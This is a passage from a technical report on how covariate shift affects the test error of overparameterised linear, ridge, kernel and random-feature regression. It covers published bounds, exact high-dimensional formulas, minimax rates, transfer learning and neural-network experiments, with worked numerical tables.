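Here B_major is the theorem's bound for a ground truth without a minor part. The second term is valid because I − P cannot lengthen a vector. This term can be much too large, but it does not vanish when the training variance does. The problem does not arise in the simulations because their ground truths have no weight in the minor directions.

### When ridge regression is slow

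The variance bound is large when the test inputs vary much more than the training inputs in the minor directions. Tang and colleagues study an example in which the ground truth lies in k major directions, where the training inputs have variance 1, and the training inputs have variance about 1/√n in about √n minor directions.

If the test inputs vary only in the major directions, ridge regression with penalty √n has an excess risk of order 1/n. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the excess risk with the same penalty does not go to zero. Tang and colleagues prove that in this second case no penalty makes the excess risk fall faster than 1/√n.

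An approximate calculation shows the trade-off. A direction with training variance λᵢ provides information nλᵢ. Ridge regression with penalty μ multiplies its signal by nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + μ) and gives the parameter a noise variance of v²nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + μ)². Summing over the √n minor directions gives the noise column below, and the lost part of the major signal gives the other. (The calculation is the author's own. It sets the constants in the example to 1 and leaves out the noise in the major directions, which is at most of order v²/n.)

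| Penalty μ | Noise in the minor directions | Signal lost in the major directions |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | v² | close to 0 |
| √n | v²/4 | ‖θ*‖²/n |
| n^0.75 | v²/√n | ‖θ*‖²/√n |
| n | v²/n | ‖θ*‖²/4 |

A single penalty has to suppress noise in the minor directions without shrinking the signal in the major ones. The best compromise is a penalty of n^0.75, where the errors from noise and shrinkage are both of order 1/√n.

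### Principal component regression

Principal component regression avoids this compromise by treating the two kinds of direction separately. Tang and colleagues analyse a version that uses half of the data to estimate the k directions in which the inputs vary most, then fits ordinary least squares on the other half using only those directions. All other directions get a weight of zero.

If θ* has no weight in the minor directions, the excess risk is at most of order

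v² tr(T)/n + ‖θ*‖² (λ₁/λₖ)² ‖Σ̃‖ Δ²,

where Δ is the distance between the true and estimated major subspaces. In the example, Δ is of order 1/√n, so the whole bound is of order 1/n. The method needs a clear gap between the major and minor variances, but it doesn't need a large number of minor directions.

In simulations of the example, the excess risk of principal component regression had a log-log slope of −0.99. The best slope for ridge regression was −0.48, with penalty n^0.75. These values match the predicted rates of 1/n and 1/√n.

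The simulated models had 10 + √n parameters (rounded down), which is fewer than n for all but the smallest samples. Their training inputs therefore spanned the whole parameter space, leaving no off-span component. Ridge regression converged slowly because of noise in directions where the training inputs had only small components.

The fast rate also depends on the signal lying in the major directions. If θ* had a weight of 0.1 in a minor direction with test variance 1, perfect knowledge of the major subspace would still leave a squared error of 0.01, however much training data there was.

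### Directions with no training variance

The bounds differ most when the training inputs have exactly zero variance along some direction j. Such a direction is orthogonal to every training input. If the covariances commute, the exact formula assigns it a noise error of zero and a bias of λ̃ⱼθ*ⱼ². The bounds compare as follows, up to constants:

| Result | Noise term for direction j | Signal term for direction j |
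|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0 | λ̃ⱼθ*ⱼ² |
| Mallinar and colleagues, lower bound | 0 | λ̃ⱼθ*ⱼ² |
| Mallinar and colleagues, upper bound | 0 | λ̃ⱼ‖θ*‖² |
| Tang and colleagues, Theorem 2 as printed | 0 | 0 if θ* lies entirely along j, which is too low |
| Tang and colleagues, principal component regression | 0 | excluded, because the theorem assumes θ*ⱼ = 0 |

The entries for Mallinar and colleagues are limits as λⱼ goes to zero. The simplified model with factors α and β cannot describe this case, because multiplying a variance of zero by β leaves it at zero. The classification into helpful and harmful shifts therefore does not cover shifts that introduce new directions.

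In the two-block example, where only the test inputs vary in the last 500 coordinates, θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀ with noisy labels gives an expected excess risk of about

0.5 + σ² + v².

The noise term doesn't depend on σ. For the new coordinates, the lower bound of Mallinar and colleagues has the correct signal term, σ². Their upper bound has 1,000σ², because it charges each of the 500 coordinates for ‖θ*‖² = 2. (The calculations for this example are the author's own.)

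### The best that any method can do

A minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a given set of ground truths. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, derive it for linear regression on data from several sources with different covariances. If the covariances commute, the ground truth has length at most B and the signal is not too large relative to the noise, their result has a simple form. A method can do one of two things with each direction:

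- **Estimate it.** This adds about λ̃ⱼ/Mⱼ to the risk, where Mⱼ is the total information about the direction. Each source contributes its number of examples times its variance in that direction, divided by its noise variance.
- **Leave it out.** The directions left out together add B² times the largest test variance among them.

With a single training distribution, estimating direction j adds v²λ̃ⱼ/(nλⱼ) to the risk. The same variance ratio appears in the major term of Mallinar and colleagues, so it is not specific to minimum-norm interpolation. If λⱼ is zero, the added risk is infinite, so every method has to leave the direction out, and the worst-case risk is at least of order B²λ̃ⱼ.

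The minimax result also helps compare ridge and principal component regression. In that example, estimating all the minor directions adds about v² in total to the worst-case risk, and leaving them out adds B². Neither amount shrinks to zero as n grows, so no method's worst-case risk over all ground truths of length at most B goes to zero. This application of the minimax result is the author's own. Principal component regression reaches a rate of 1/n because the theorem restricts the ground truth to the major directions.

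The same obstacle arises in theories for nonlinear functions. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) proves optimal rates for kernel methods that weight each training example by the ratio of test density to training density, assuming that this ratio exists and is bounded or rarely very large. The ratio does not exist in the two-block example with σ > 0.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, uses the average of p(x)^(−γ) over the test distribution, where p is the training density. The larger the γ for which this average is finite, the faster the error is guaranteed to fall with the sample size n, up to the usual rate without shift. If the test distribution gives positive probability to a region where p is zero, the average is infinite for every positive γ, and the error is no longer guaranteed to fall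 as n grows.

### Labelled examples from the test distribution

The formula of Wu and colleagues also shows how much labels from the test distribution help. With noise variance v², m labelled test examples add mλ̃ⱼ/v² to Mⱼ. If the original training data have no component in direction j, these examples reduce the error from estimating that direction from infinity to v²/m.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study a two-step method for combining the datasets. They first compute the minimum-norm interpolator of the old data, then choose the exact fit to the new data that is closest to that interpolator. Gradient descent on the new data finds the same solution when it starts from the old model.

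Suppose all inputs have variance 1 in each of d dimensions and the two datasets share the same θ*. With m new and n old examples, both fewer than d − 1, the expected bias is

(1 − m/d)(1 − n/d)‖θ*‖².

The bias is smaller than with the new data alone, but the old labels add noise. For 1,000 dimensions, 50 new examples, ‖θ*‖² = 10 and v² = 1, the formulas of Kim and colleagues give these expected excess risks:

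| Old examples | Bias | Noise from the old labels | Noise from the new labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 9.6 |
| 683 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| 950 | 0.5 | 18.4 | 0.05 | 18.9 |

The best number of old examples is about 683. Adding more does more harm than good, because an exact fit becomes very sensitive to noise as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions.

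For general covariances, Kim and colleagues assume that Σ̃Σ⁻¹ is bounded, where Σ is the covariance of the old data. This rules out directions in which the old inputs have no component. The old model has zero weight in those directions, so it has nothing to transfer.

Wu and colleagues also identify cases in which two datasets together give a faster rate than either one alone. The old inputs must vary much more than the new ones in the minor directions of the new distribution, and the old dataset must be smaller, but not too small. For example, let the j-th variance be j⁻² in the old data and j⁻⁶ in the new data. With n new examples, n^0.75 old ones and a sufficiently smooth ground truth, the minimax rates are:

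| Data | Minimax rate |
|---|---|
| old only | n^(−0.75) |
| new only | n^(−0.88) |
| both | n^(−0.94) |

The variances and smoothness come from simulations in Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, and the rates follow from the published formulas. The smaller dataset helps because its inputs vary far more in the later directions. In the tenth direction, their variance is 10,000 times larger than in the larger dataset.

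Shabanzadeh and colleagues show that training on the new data can reach the combined rate without access to the old data. Pretraining with ridge regression and then fine-tuning with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent is enough. The best pretraining penalty can be chosen without knowing the new distribution, so one pretrained model can be used for several later tasks.

They also pretrained the language model GPT-2 small on educational web text and fine-tuned it on Python code. When the amount of pretraining text grew with the amount of code, the loss on code at first fell faster than with either dataset alone. The advantage shrank when they trained on the code for several passes.

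## Exact error formulas in the high-dimensional limit

The bounds in the previous section contain unknown constants, so we often cannot use them to determine whether a particular shift raises the error, or by how much. We can calculate the error exactly in the limit where d and n both grow while their ratio c = d/n stays fixed. Individual entries of the data matrix remain random in this limit, but the error depends on averages over many directions, which converge to fixed numbers that we can calculate with random-matrix theory.

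### The formula for linear regression

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, give the limit for ridge regression, which minimises ‖y − Xθ‖²/n + μ‖θ‖². Setting μ = 0 gives the minimum-norm interpolator. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training inputs along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, and rᵢ the variance of the test inputs along the same vector. The calculation starts with an effective penalty κ, which solves

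κ = μ + (κ/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

On average, training recovers the fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the ground truth's weight in direction i. For the minimum-norm interpolator with d > n, these fractions add up to n. The part that training misses on average is e = κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹θ*, and the excess risk is

eᵀΣ̃e + A(eᵀΣe + v²),

A = [Σᵢ rᵢλᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)²] / [n − Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²].

This arrangement of the published formula is original to this report. The term eᵀΣ̃e is the error of the average fitted model. The rest of the error comes from variation between random training sets, and missed signal affects this part in the same way as extra label noise.

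A direction with λᵢ = 0 has a recovered fraction of zero for every n and every penalty, so it adds its full rᵢθ*ᵢ² to the test error if the covariances commute. In the two-block example with θ* = e₁ + e₁₅₀₀, κ and A are both 1, and the formula gives 0.5 + σ² + v², the same value as before. Patil and colleagues formally require every training variance to stay above some positive constant. This example violates that condition, but the formula still gives the right value.

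### Ordering shifts by difficulty

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, looked for a way to rank shifts without reference to a particular model. They call one shift easier than another if it meets two conditions:

- The ratio of its test variance rᵢ to the other shift's never falls as the training variance λᵢ rises.
- Its total test variance is no larger.

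A hard shift therefore moves test variance from the major training directions to the minor ones. The ordering is only partial, and many pairs of shifts cannot be compared.

Ordinary linear regression with n > d + 1 shows where the definition comes from. Its error is v²/(n − d − 1) times the sum of rᵢ/λᵢ, so test variance costs most where training variance is small. The table uses four training variances from the paper and three rearrangements of them. (The last column is the author's own calculation.)

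| | Variances in the four directions | Compared with no shift | Error relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.6, 0.24, 0.12, 0.04 | – | 1 |
| Shift 1 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.24, 0.6 | harder | 4.4 |
| Shift 2 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.6, 0.24 | harder | 2.9 |
| Shift 3 | 0.24, 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 | not comparable | 4.1 |

Shifts 1 and 2 are not comparable with each other either. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that, for such pairs, which shift gives the larger error can depend on the model.

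Their main results concern random feature regression, which passes each input through a layer of N neurons with fixed random weights and then fits a ridge regression on the N outputs. If training and test inputs have the same total variance, a harder shift never lowers the bias. It also never lowers the total error if the label noise is at most ω, a constant that measures how nonlinear the neurons are. For ReLU neurons (which output the larger of their input and zero) and inputs with an average variance of 1, ω is about 0.36.

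The shifts that Mallinar and colleagues describe, which help at one level of overparameterisation and hurt at another, do not contradict this. The reversal concerns only the noise term. Doubling the major variances can also raise the total test variance, and the ordering does not apply when it does.

### Why extra features do not remove off-span error

Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that, once N exceeds n, adding features never increases the test error under shift. The gap between the errors on a harder and an easier shift does not grow either. The proof assumes:

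- Gaussian inputs with positive variance in every direction
- a random ground truth with the same expected weight in every direction
- no ridge penalty
- equal total variance in training and test, or some weaker conditions on the neurons

"Overparameterised" here means that the model has more features than training examples, whatever the input dimension. Most of the paper's plots use twice as many training examples as input dimensions, so the training inputs span the whole input space and no test input has a component outside that span.

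Even if the error never increases as features are added, it can level off above zero. With unlimited features, the model becomes equivalent to ridge regression on the original inputs, with ω added to the penalty. Random features are functions of the same inputs, so they carry no information about directions in which those inputs never vary.

Suppose the training inputs have variance 1.5 in two thirds of the directions and almost none in the rest, while the test inputs have variance 1 everywhere. There are a third as many examples as dimensions, no label noise and no penalty, and the neurons are linear. For linear neurons, the formula reduces to the error at unlimited width times N/(N − n). (The reduction and the example are the author's own.)

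| Features per example | Error without shift | Error with shift | Part from the missing third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

More training examples would remove the other half of the shifted error, but not the 0.33.

The shifted error in this table is always 4/3 of the unshifted error. More generally, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the two errors lie on a straight line as the number of features varies, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts. This linear relationship fails when there are fewer features than examples. They connect it to the observation that when image classifiers gain 1.0 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 test set, they tend to gain 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. The theorem covers squared error in models that differ only in width, so it is only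 a possible explanation for that pattern.

### One dominant direction

Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, study inputs with equal variance in all directions except one, the spike. Take the common variance as 1, the variance along the spike direction u as 1 + γ, and test inputs from the training distribution. For d > n, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is

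v²/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c) [ ‖θ*‖² + (θ*·u)² γ(c² − 2c − γ)/(γ + c)² ].

The noise term v²/(c − 1) shrinks as d grows. The term (1 − 1/c)‖θ*‖² is the error without a spike, when the training span captures a share 1/c of the ground truth. The last term corrects for alignment between the ground truth and the spike. It lowers the error only if

γ > c(c − 2).

Two effects compete here. A stronger spike lets training recover more of the weight along u, but it also makes the inputs larger along u, which magnifies whatever error remains. For c = 10, a ground truth of length 1 and no noise, the formula gives these values. (The numbers and the last column are the author's own.)

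| Spike strength γ | Error, θ* orthogonal to u | Error, θ* parallel to u | Parallel error as a share of response variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 28% |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01% |

Alignment hurts up to γ = 80 and helps beyond it. At c = 2 or less, it helps for any spike.

Li and Sonthalia call overfitting catastrophic if the error grows without limit as c increases. With θ* parallel to u, this happens whenever γ grows with c but more slowly than c². The responses also grow, so catastrophic overfitting in this sense does not imply that the model explains little of their variance. At γ = c, the error is about c/4 and the response variance about c, so the model still explains three quarters of that variance. If γ grows like c^1.5, the error goes to infinity while its share of the response variance goes to zero.

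For what they call covariate shift, Li and Sonthalia split each input into a spike part z and a remainder a, and let the response depend on them with separate coefficients:

response = α_Z z·θ* + α_A a·θ* + noise.

The coefficients can also change between training and test. Overfitting is catastrophic if α_Z changes, θ* is not orthogonal to u, and γ grows with c at any rate. The model has learned the old coefficient, and the spike's variance multiplies the squared difference between old and new. A larger spike therefore increases the error, although it eventually helps when there is no shift. However, changing α_Z alters the relation between input and response, so this is not covariate shift in the usual sense.

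Their most general theorem also allows the spike strength to change from γ to γ̃ while the coefficients stay the same, which is true covariate shift. For θ* parallel to u and no noise, the error is

((c − 1)/(c + γ))² [1 + γ̃ + (1 + γ)/(c − 1)].

With c = 10 and a training spike of 80, raising the test spike from 80 to 800 raises the error from 0.9 to 8.1, which is still only 1% of the response variance. Without any spike in training, a test spike of 80 gives an error of 66, or 81% of the response variance. (This special case and its numbers are the author's own.)

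### The best ridge penalty under shift

A covariate shift does not always change the best ridge penalty. Patil and colleagues prove that if the ground truth is random with the same expected weight in every direction, the best penalty is c divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, for every test covariance. When the prior and noise are Gaussian, this is because ridge regression at that penalty gives the Bayesian posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error at each input separately. The best penalty therefore does not depend on the test inputs, so one can tune it on held-out training data.

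Tripuraneni and colleagues also find that the best penalty does not depend on the shift for random features when N is unlimited and the total variances match. The best penalty is then proportional to v² − ω. It is negative when the label noise is below ω, because the nonlinearity already penalises the parameters too much. The shift does matter when there are few features. In their simulations with N below n, the best penalty was far larger for a hard shift than for unshifted data.

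For a fixed ground truth, the best penalty can be negative because of the shift itself. When d < n, Patil and colleagues show that covariate shift never makes it negative. When d > n and all training variances are 1, they show that it is negative if

θ*ᵀΣ̃θ* > r̄ [ ‖θ*‖² + (c/(c − 1))³ v² ],

where r̄ is the average test variance. (The published condition divides θ*ᵀΣ̃θ* and ‖θ*‖² by d. The version here follows from the risk formula, and the two agree when there is no noise.) In words, the test inputs must vary more along θ* than along an average direction, by a margin that depends on the noise. If v² is 5% of ‖θ*‖², the required ratio is 1.4 at c = 2 and 1.07 at c = 10.

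The minimum-norm interpolator shrinks the weight along θ* to 1/c of its true value on average, and a negative penalty undoes some of that shrinkage at the cost of more variation between training sets. Take c = 2, no noise, ‖θ*‖ = 1, an average test variance of 1 and a test variance of 10 along θ*. The best penalty is about −0.16 and lowers the error from 2.75 to 1.88. On unshifted data, the same penalty raises the error from 0.50 to 0.72. (The example is the author's own.)

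Patil and colleagues also fitted ridge regression to MNIST digits and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits, 0.48 without fours, 0 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours.

Finding such a penalty without labels from the test distribution remains difficult. Patil and colleagues do not address data-dependent tuning. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) compute a near-optimal penalty from the training sample, but their procedure targets error on unshifted data. The fit also becomes unstable as a negative penalty approaches minus the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, which limits how negative the penalty can be. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) proposes running gradient descent on the negative-penalty objective and stopping early, but this requires tuning the stopping time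 as well as the penalty.

No penalty, positive or negative, helps with directions missing from training, because every ridge solution lies in the training span.

### Kernel regression

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula of the same form for nonlinear functions. They expand the true function in the kernel's eigenfunctions φᵢ, which are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 under the training distribution. Regression on n examples recovers the fraction nηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ) of the i-th coefficient, where ηᵢ is the eigenvalue and κ is again found by solving a separate equation. The shift enters the formula through an overlap matrix, whose (i, j) entry is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test distribution. Without shift, this is the identity matrix.

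Canatar and colleagues used the formula to search for helpful and harmful shifts. They took 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines and adjusted each image's probability in the test distribution to minimise or maximise the predicted error. The errors of kernel regression and of networks with 2,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted curves, including the one where the shift reduced the error.

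In the linear case, they let the training inputs vary equally in M of the D dimensions and not at all in the others, while the test inputs have variance 1 in every dimension. Without noise or penalty, the error for n < M is

(1 − n/M) S + (squared weight of θ* in the other dimensions),

where S is the squared weight of θ* in the M training dimensions. For n ≥ M, only the second part remains. In one of their examples D is 120, about 99.5% of the squared weight lies in the first 40 dimensions, and the rest lies in the next 20. The formula gives these errors for a ground truth of length 1. (The values are the author's own.)

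| Training examples | M = 30 | M = 40 | M = 60 | M = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.50 |

With 40 examples, it is better to leave 20 relevant dimensions out of the training data than to cover them, because the examples are then enough to learn the other 40 dimensions. Omitting the 20 causes an error of 0.005 that more data from the same distribution cannot remove. At M = 30, this error is 0.25.

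### Training data from several sources

More recent work applies the same methods to mixed training sets. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2024) fits one minimum-norm interpolator to source and target data together. A larger difference between the two covariances lowers the error on the target when the source sample is small relative to d, but raises it when the sample is large. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) compares one model trained on all sources with an average of models trained on each. With a random ground truth and well-chosen penalties, the single model always has the lower error. Without a penalty, the average has the lower error only when the total number of examples is close to d, where the single model is very sensitive to noise.

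Both papers assume that the training variances lie between two positive constants, so neither covers a source that lacks a direction entirely.

### What exactness adds to the bounds

The previous section estimated the noise error for 60 examples and 10 major directions by setting all unknown constants to 1. The exact formula supplies the constants. The table assumes that the major variances are much larger than κ. The shifts are the same as before: A raises the major variances and lowers the minor ones, and B does the opposite. (The exact values are the author's own calculation, in units of v².)

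| Dimensions | Method | No shift | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | bound, constants set to 1 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 110 | exact limit | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1,210 | bound, constants set to 1 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 1,210 | exact limit | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The bound gives the correct direction for every effect, but it is too low by about half at 110 dimensions. It also places the point where shift A turns from helpful to harmful at 334 dimensions, while the exact formula gives 235. Thresholds such as γ = c(c − 2) and the sign of the best penalty depend on the exact constants, so bounds with unknown constants cannot determine them.

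The exact formulas need stronger assumptions. Most require d and n to grow in proportion, which excludes exponential growth of d with n, the setting where benign overfitting is easiest to obtain. They also typically require inputs that are linear transformations of independent random numbers, and variances that stay between fixed limits. The kernel formula was derived with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

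Recent work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) rederives earlier covariate-shift formulas by a different method and extends them to models partway through training. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) proves that, for test inputs from the training distribution, the formulas for kernel ridge regression remain accurate when the input variances follow a power law. The limit is also a good approximation at moderate sizes. Simulations by Tripuraneni and colleagues with 512 input dimensions agree closely with their predictions.

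Even the exact formulas depend on the unknown θ*. They either include it as an input or replace it with a random vector with equal expected weight in every direction, as in the earlier average-case formula. In the example with a missing third, the 0.33 comes entirely from this equal-weight assumption.

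## Tests of the theory on image data and neural networks

The formulas so far describe linear models, mostly with Gaussian inputs. One way to check how much of the theory carries over to photographs and neural networks is to replace a network with a linear approximation and test the theory's assumptions on it. Another is to train a model on real data and compare its errors with the predictions.

### Linearising a network

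The output f(x; θ) of a neural network is not a linear function of its parameters θ. Close to the starting parameters θ₀, however, it is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, taken at θ₀. This vector has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the output changes with that parameter.

Training the approximate model is linear regression on these gradients. The parameter vector is now θ − θ₀, which starts at zero, so the results about minimum-norm interpolators and spans apply to gradient vectors instead of raw inputs. The dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) measures the similarity of two inputs and is called the neural tangent kernel.

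For example, a network with a single hidden neuron could compute a·max(0, bx), with a = 1 and b = 2 at the start. For positive x, the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (2x, x). If both parameters rise by 0.1, the true output is 2.31x and the linear approximation gives 2.3x. For negative x, the gradient is (0, 0), so training cannot change the linearised network's output.

### Gradient vectors of corrupted photographs

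Yu and colleagues used gradient vectors to check the assumptions behind Proposition 4.4, their bound on the test loss. They randomly sampled 500,000 of the 11,177,025 parameters in ResNet18, an image network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They then computed the gradients for 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and for 5,000 images from each dataset in CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 18 types of corruption, such as snow and blur, at five levels of severity.

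To check the equal-norm assumption, ‖Pθ*‖ = ‖P̃θ*‖, they compared the lengths of the shortest exact fits to the training labels and to the true test labels. On most of the corrupted datasets, the two lengths differed by at most a factor of two.

A factor of two can still matter a lot for the bound, which depends on the squared lengths left after subtracting the shared major component. Suppose ‖Pθ*‖² is 1, half of it in the major directions, and ‖P̃θ*‖ is twice as long. The minor parts then have squared lengths of 0.5 and 3.5, and the upper bound on the loss is seven times too low. If the major directions hold 90% of ‖Pθ*‖², it is 31 times too low. (The calculation is the author's own.)

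To check the spectral assumption, Yu and colleagues computed the first 300 eigenvectors for the training images and for the snow images, and plotted the absolute dot product of every pair. The eigenvectors of the two datasets aligned well up to about the 200th, and later ones were closer to orthogonal. The eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank.

They also computed the linear Projection Norm from the gradient vectors and compared it with the error rate of the real network after ordinary fine-tuning. Across the corrupted datasets, a straight-line fit on this norm explained 91% of the variance in the error rate (R² = 0.914). For the full method, which retrains the network itself, R² was 0.962.

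The linear quantity therefore predicts which of these corruptions are harder for the real network. But this doesn't test the bound, which concerns the linearised model's squared loss and also involves the eigenvalues. A high R² doesn't confirm the assumptions either, since average confidence reached an R² of 0.847 for the same network.

### Small overlaps add up

The proof of the proposition requires every minor training direction to be orthogonal to every minor test direction. With k = 200, each dataset has about 4,800 minor directions, but the plot covers only the first 100.

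Even a plot of all 4,800 could be misleading. If v is a minor test direction, the squared length of its projection onto the minor training subspace is the sum of its squared dot products with all the minor training directions:

‖Qv‖² = Σᵢ (uᵢ·v)², with i from 201 to 5,000.

The table shows how quickly small dot products add up. The last column is the factor (1 + c)/(1 − c) from the corrected version of the bound, where c is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two minor subspaces. (The calculations in this subsection are the author's own.)

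| Typical size of each dot product | Length of the projection, ‖Qv‖ | Extra factor in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 (random directions) | 0.10 | at least 1.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.35 | at least 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | at least 5.5 |
| 0.0144 | 1 | unlimited |

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, all four cases would look like zero, even the last row, where v lies entirely inside the minor training subspace. If we randomly rotate an orthonormal basis within a 4,800-dimensional subspace, the old and new basis vectors have dot products of about this size, although both sets span the same subspace.

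A direct check would be to compute c, the largest singular value of the full 4,800-by-4,800 matrix of dot products. This requires only the neural tangent kernel between the 10,000 images.

The major directions raise a similar problem, because the assumption requires their spans to be equal, not just close. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1/j and the first test direction has 1% of its squared length outside the training span. This 1% can add as much as 0.01λ₁ times the squared off-span length of θ* to the sum of squared errors. The 201st direction can add at most half as much, even if it lies entirely outside the span.

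### Blur and noise in linear classifiers

Mallinar and colleagues tested their theory of helpful and harmful shifts on pixels instead of gradients. They fitted minimum-norm interpolators to distinguish dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, using 500, 1,000 or 2,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, and tested them on blurred and noisy images from CIFAR-10-C. Real images violate the theory's assumptions that a linear function generates the labels exactly and that the training and test covariances commute.

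Blur lowers the variance of the images, and noise raises it in the minor directions. As the theory predicts, the classifiers were more accurate on blurred test images than on unaltered ones, and less accurate on noisy ones. Mallinar and colleagues chose these two corruptions because the variances of the corrupted images fitted the theory's categories, so the result does not show how often the theory is right across all types of corruption.

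They also built two mixed shifts, in which the variances of the major and minor directions change in opposite ways. The theory predicts that the effect of such a shift reverses with the degree of overparameterisation, and it did:

| Test images | Major variances | Minor variances | Mild overparameterisation | Severe overparameterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blur and noise filters | lower | higher | harmful | helpful |
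| Blur, plus noise in the 200 directions of highest variance | higher | lower | helpful | harmful |

With fewer training images, the classifiers made fewer errors, and their error rates differed less between blurred and noisy images. At medium corruption severity and with correct training labels, the excess classification error with 2,000 training images was 30% on blurred images and 47% (close to random guessing) on noisy ones. With 500 training images, it was 25% on blurred images and 31% on noisy ones.

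A short calculation explains much of the harm from noise. If we add independent noise of variance s² to every pixel, the expected squared error rises by s²‖θ̂‖². Adding training examples can only lengthen the shortest exact fit, so it makes the classifier more sensitive to noise. (The calculation is the author's own and ignores the limits on pixel values.)

The error caused by image noise differs from an error caused by directions missing from the training data. When noise is added to a photograph of a dog, only the part of the noise inside the training span changes the prediction, and the correct label stays the same. The noise also raises the variance of the outputs by s²‖θ̂‖², so the outputs reflect this shift. Experiments with noisy images therefore cannot confirm that a model's outputs fail to reflect errors from directions outside the training span.

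### Networks with many parameters but few inputs

Linear regression on raw inputs has one parameter per input dimension, but a neural network can have far more. To find out whether the number of parameters or the number of input dimensions matters, Mallinar and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 512 or 2,048 neurons. The inputs were Gaussian, the responses were a linear function plus noise, and the networks were trained until they fitted the 200 examples almost exactly.

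With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks behaved as the linear theory predicts. The error fell when the test variances decayed faster than the training variances, and it rose when they decayed more slowly. With 20 input dimensions, both shifts raised the error, though faster decay raised it less. Making the layers wider did not change this pattern.

The same happened with photographs. A ResNet18 with about 11.7 million parameters, trained to fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, did worse on blurred images and worse still on noisy ones. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a model can have many parameters without having high-dimensional inputs, and that this is usually the case in practical deep learning.

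The 50,000 images can span all 3,072 pixel dimensions, but their gradient vectors in the linearised network cannot span millions of parameter dimensions. This result could therefore still be consistent with linear theory applied to the gradient vectors. The experiments measured only pixel variances, which do not fully show how blur changes those vectors.

### Angles between tasks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes shift as an angle between subspaces. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns in context when it uses worked examples in its prompt to answer a new question without changing its parameters. Here each prompt contains inputs x with responses w·x plus noise of variance v², followed by a new input. The task vector w varies between prompts, but in training it always lies in the same r-dimensional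 subspace. At test time it comes from a second subspace, and all r principal angles between the two equal θ.

The inputs have variance 1 in every direction throughout, so this is not covariate shift. What changes is the relation between input and response.

Kwon and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified mechanism that omits the softmax. After optimal training, the layer performs a single step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples and projects the result onto the subspace of training tasks. With very long prompts, its prediction approaches x·UUᵀw, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of that subspace. It misses the rest of w, which has an expected squared length of r sin²θ, so the test error is

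r sin²θ + v².

With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°. The algebra is the same as for the minimum-norm interpolator, with training tasks in place of training inputs, but the cause of the error is different. A long prompt contains enough information to determine w, and ordinary least squares on the prompt would find it. The trained model fails because it learned a procedure that discards part of that information.

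Training on two orthogonal subspaces, with half of the tasks from each, removes the dependence on the angle. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error is then below v² + δ at every angle if the training prompts have more than

(2(r + v²) + 1)(r/δ − 1)

examples and the test prompts are at least as long. For r = 5, δ = 0.5 and no noise, this is 99 examples. The intermediate subspaces have zero probability in training, but they lie in the span of the two training subspaces. A second theorem extends the result to more than two subspaces.

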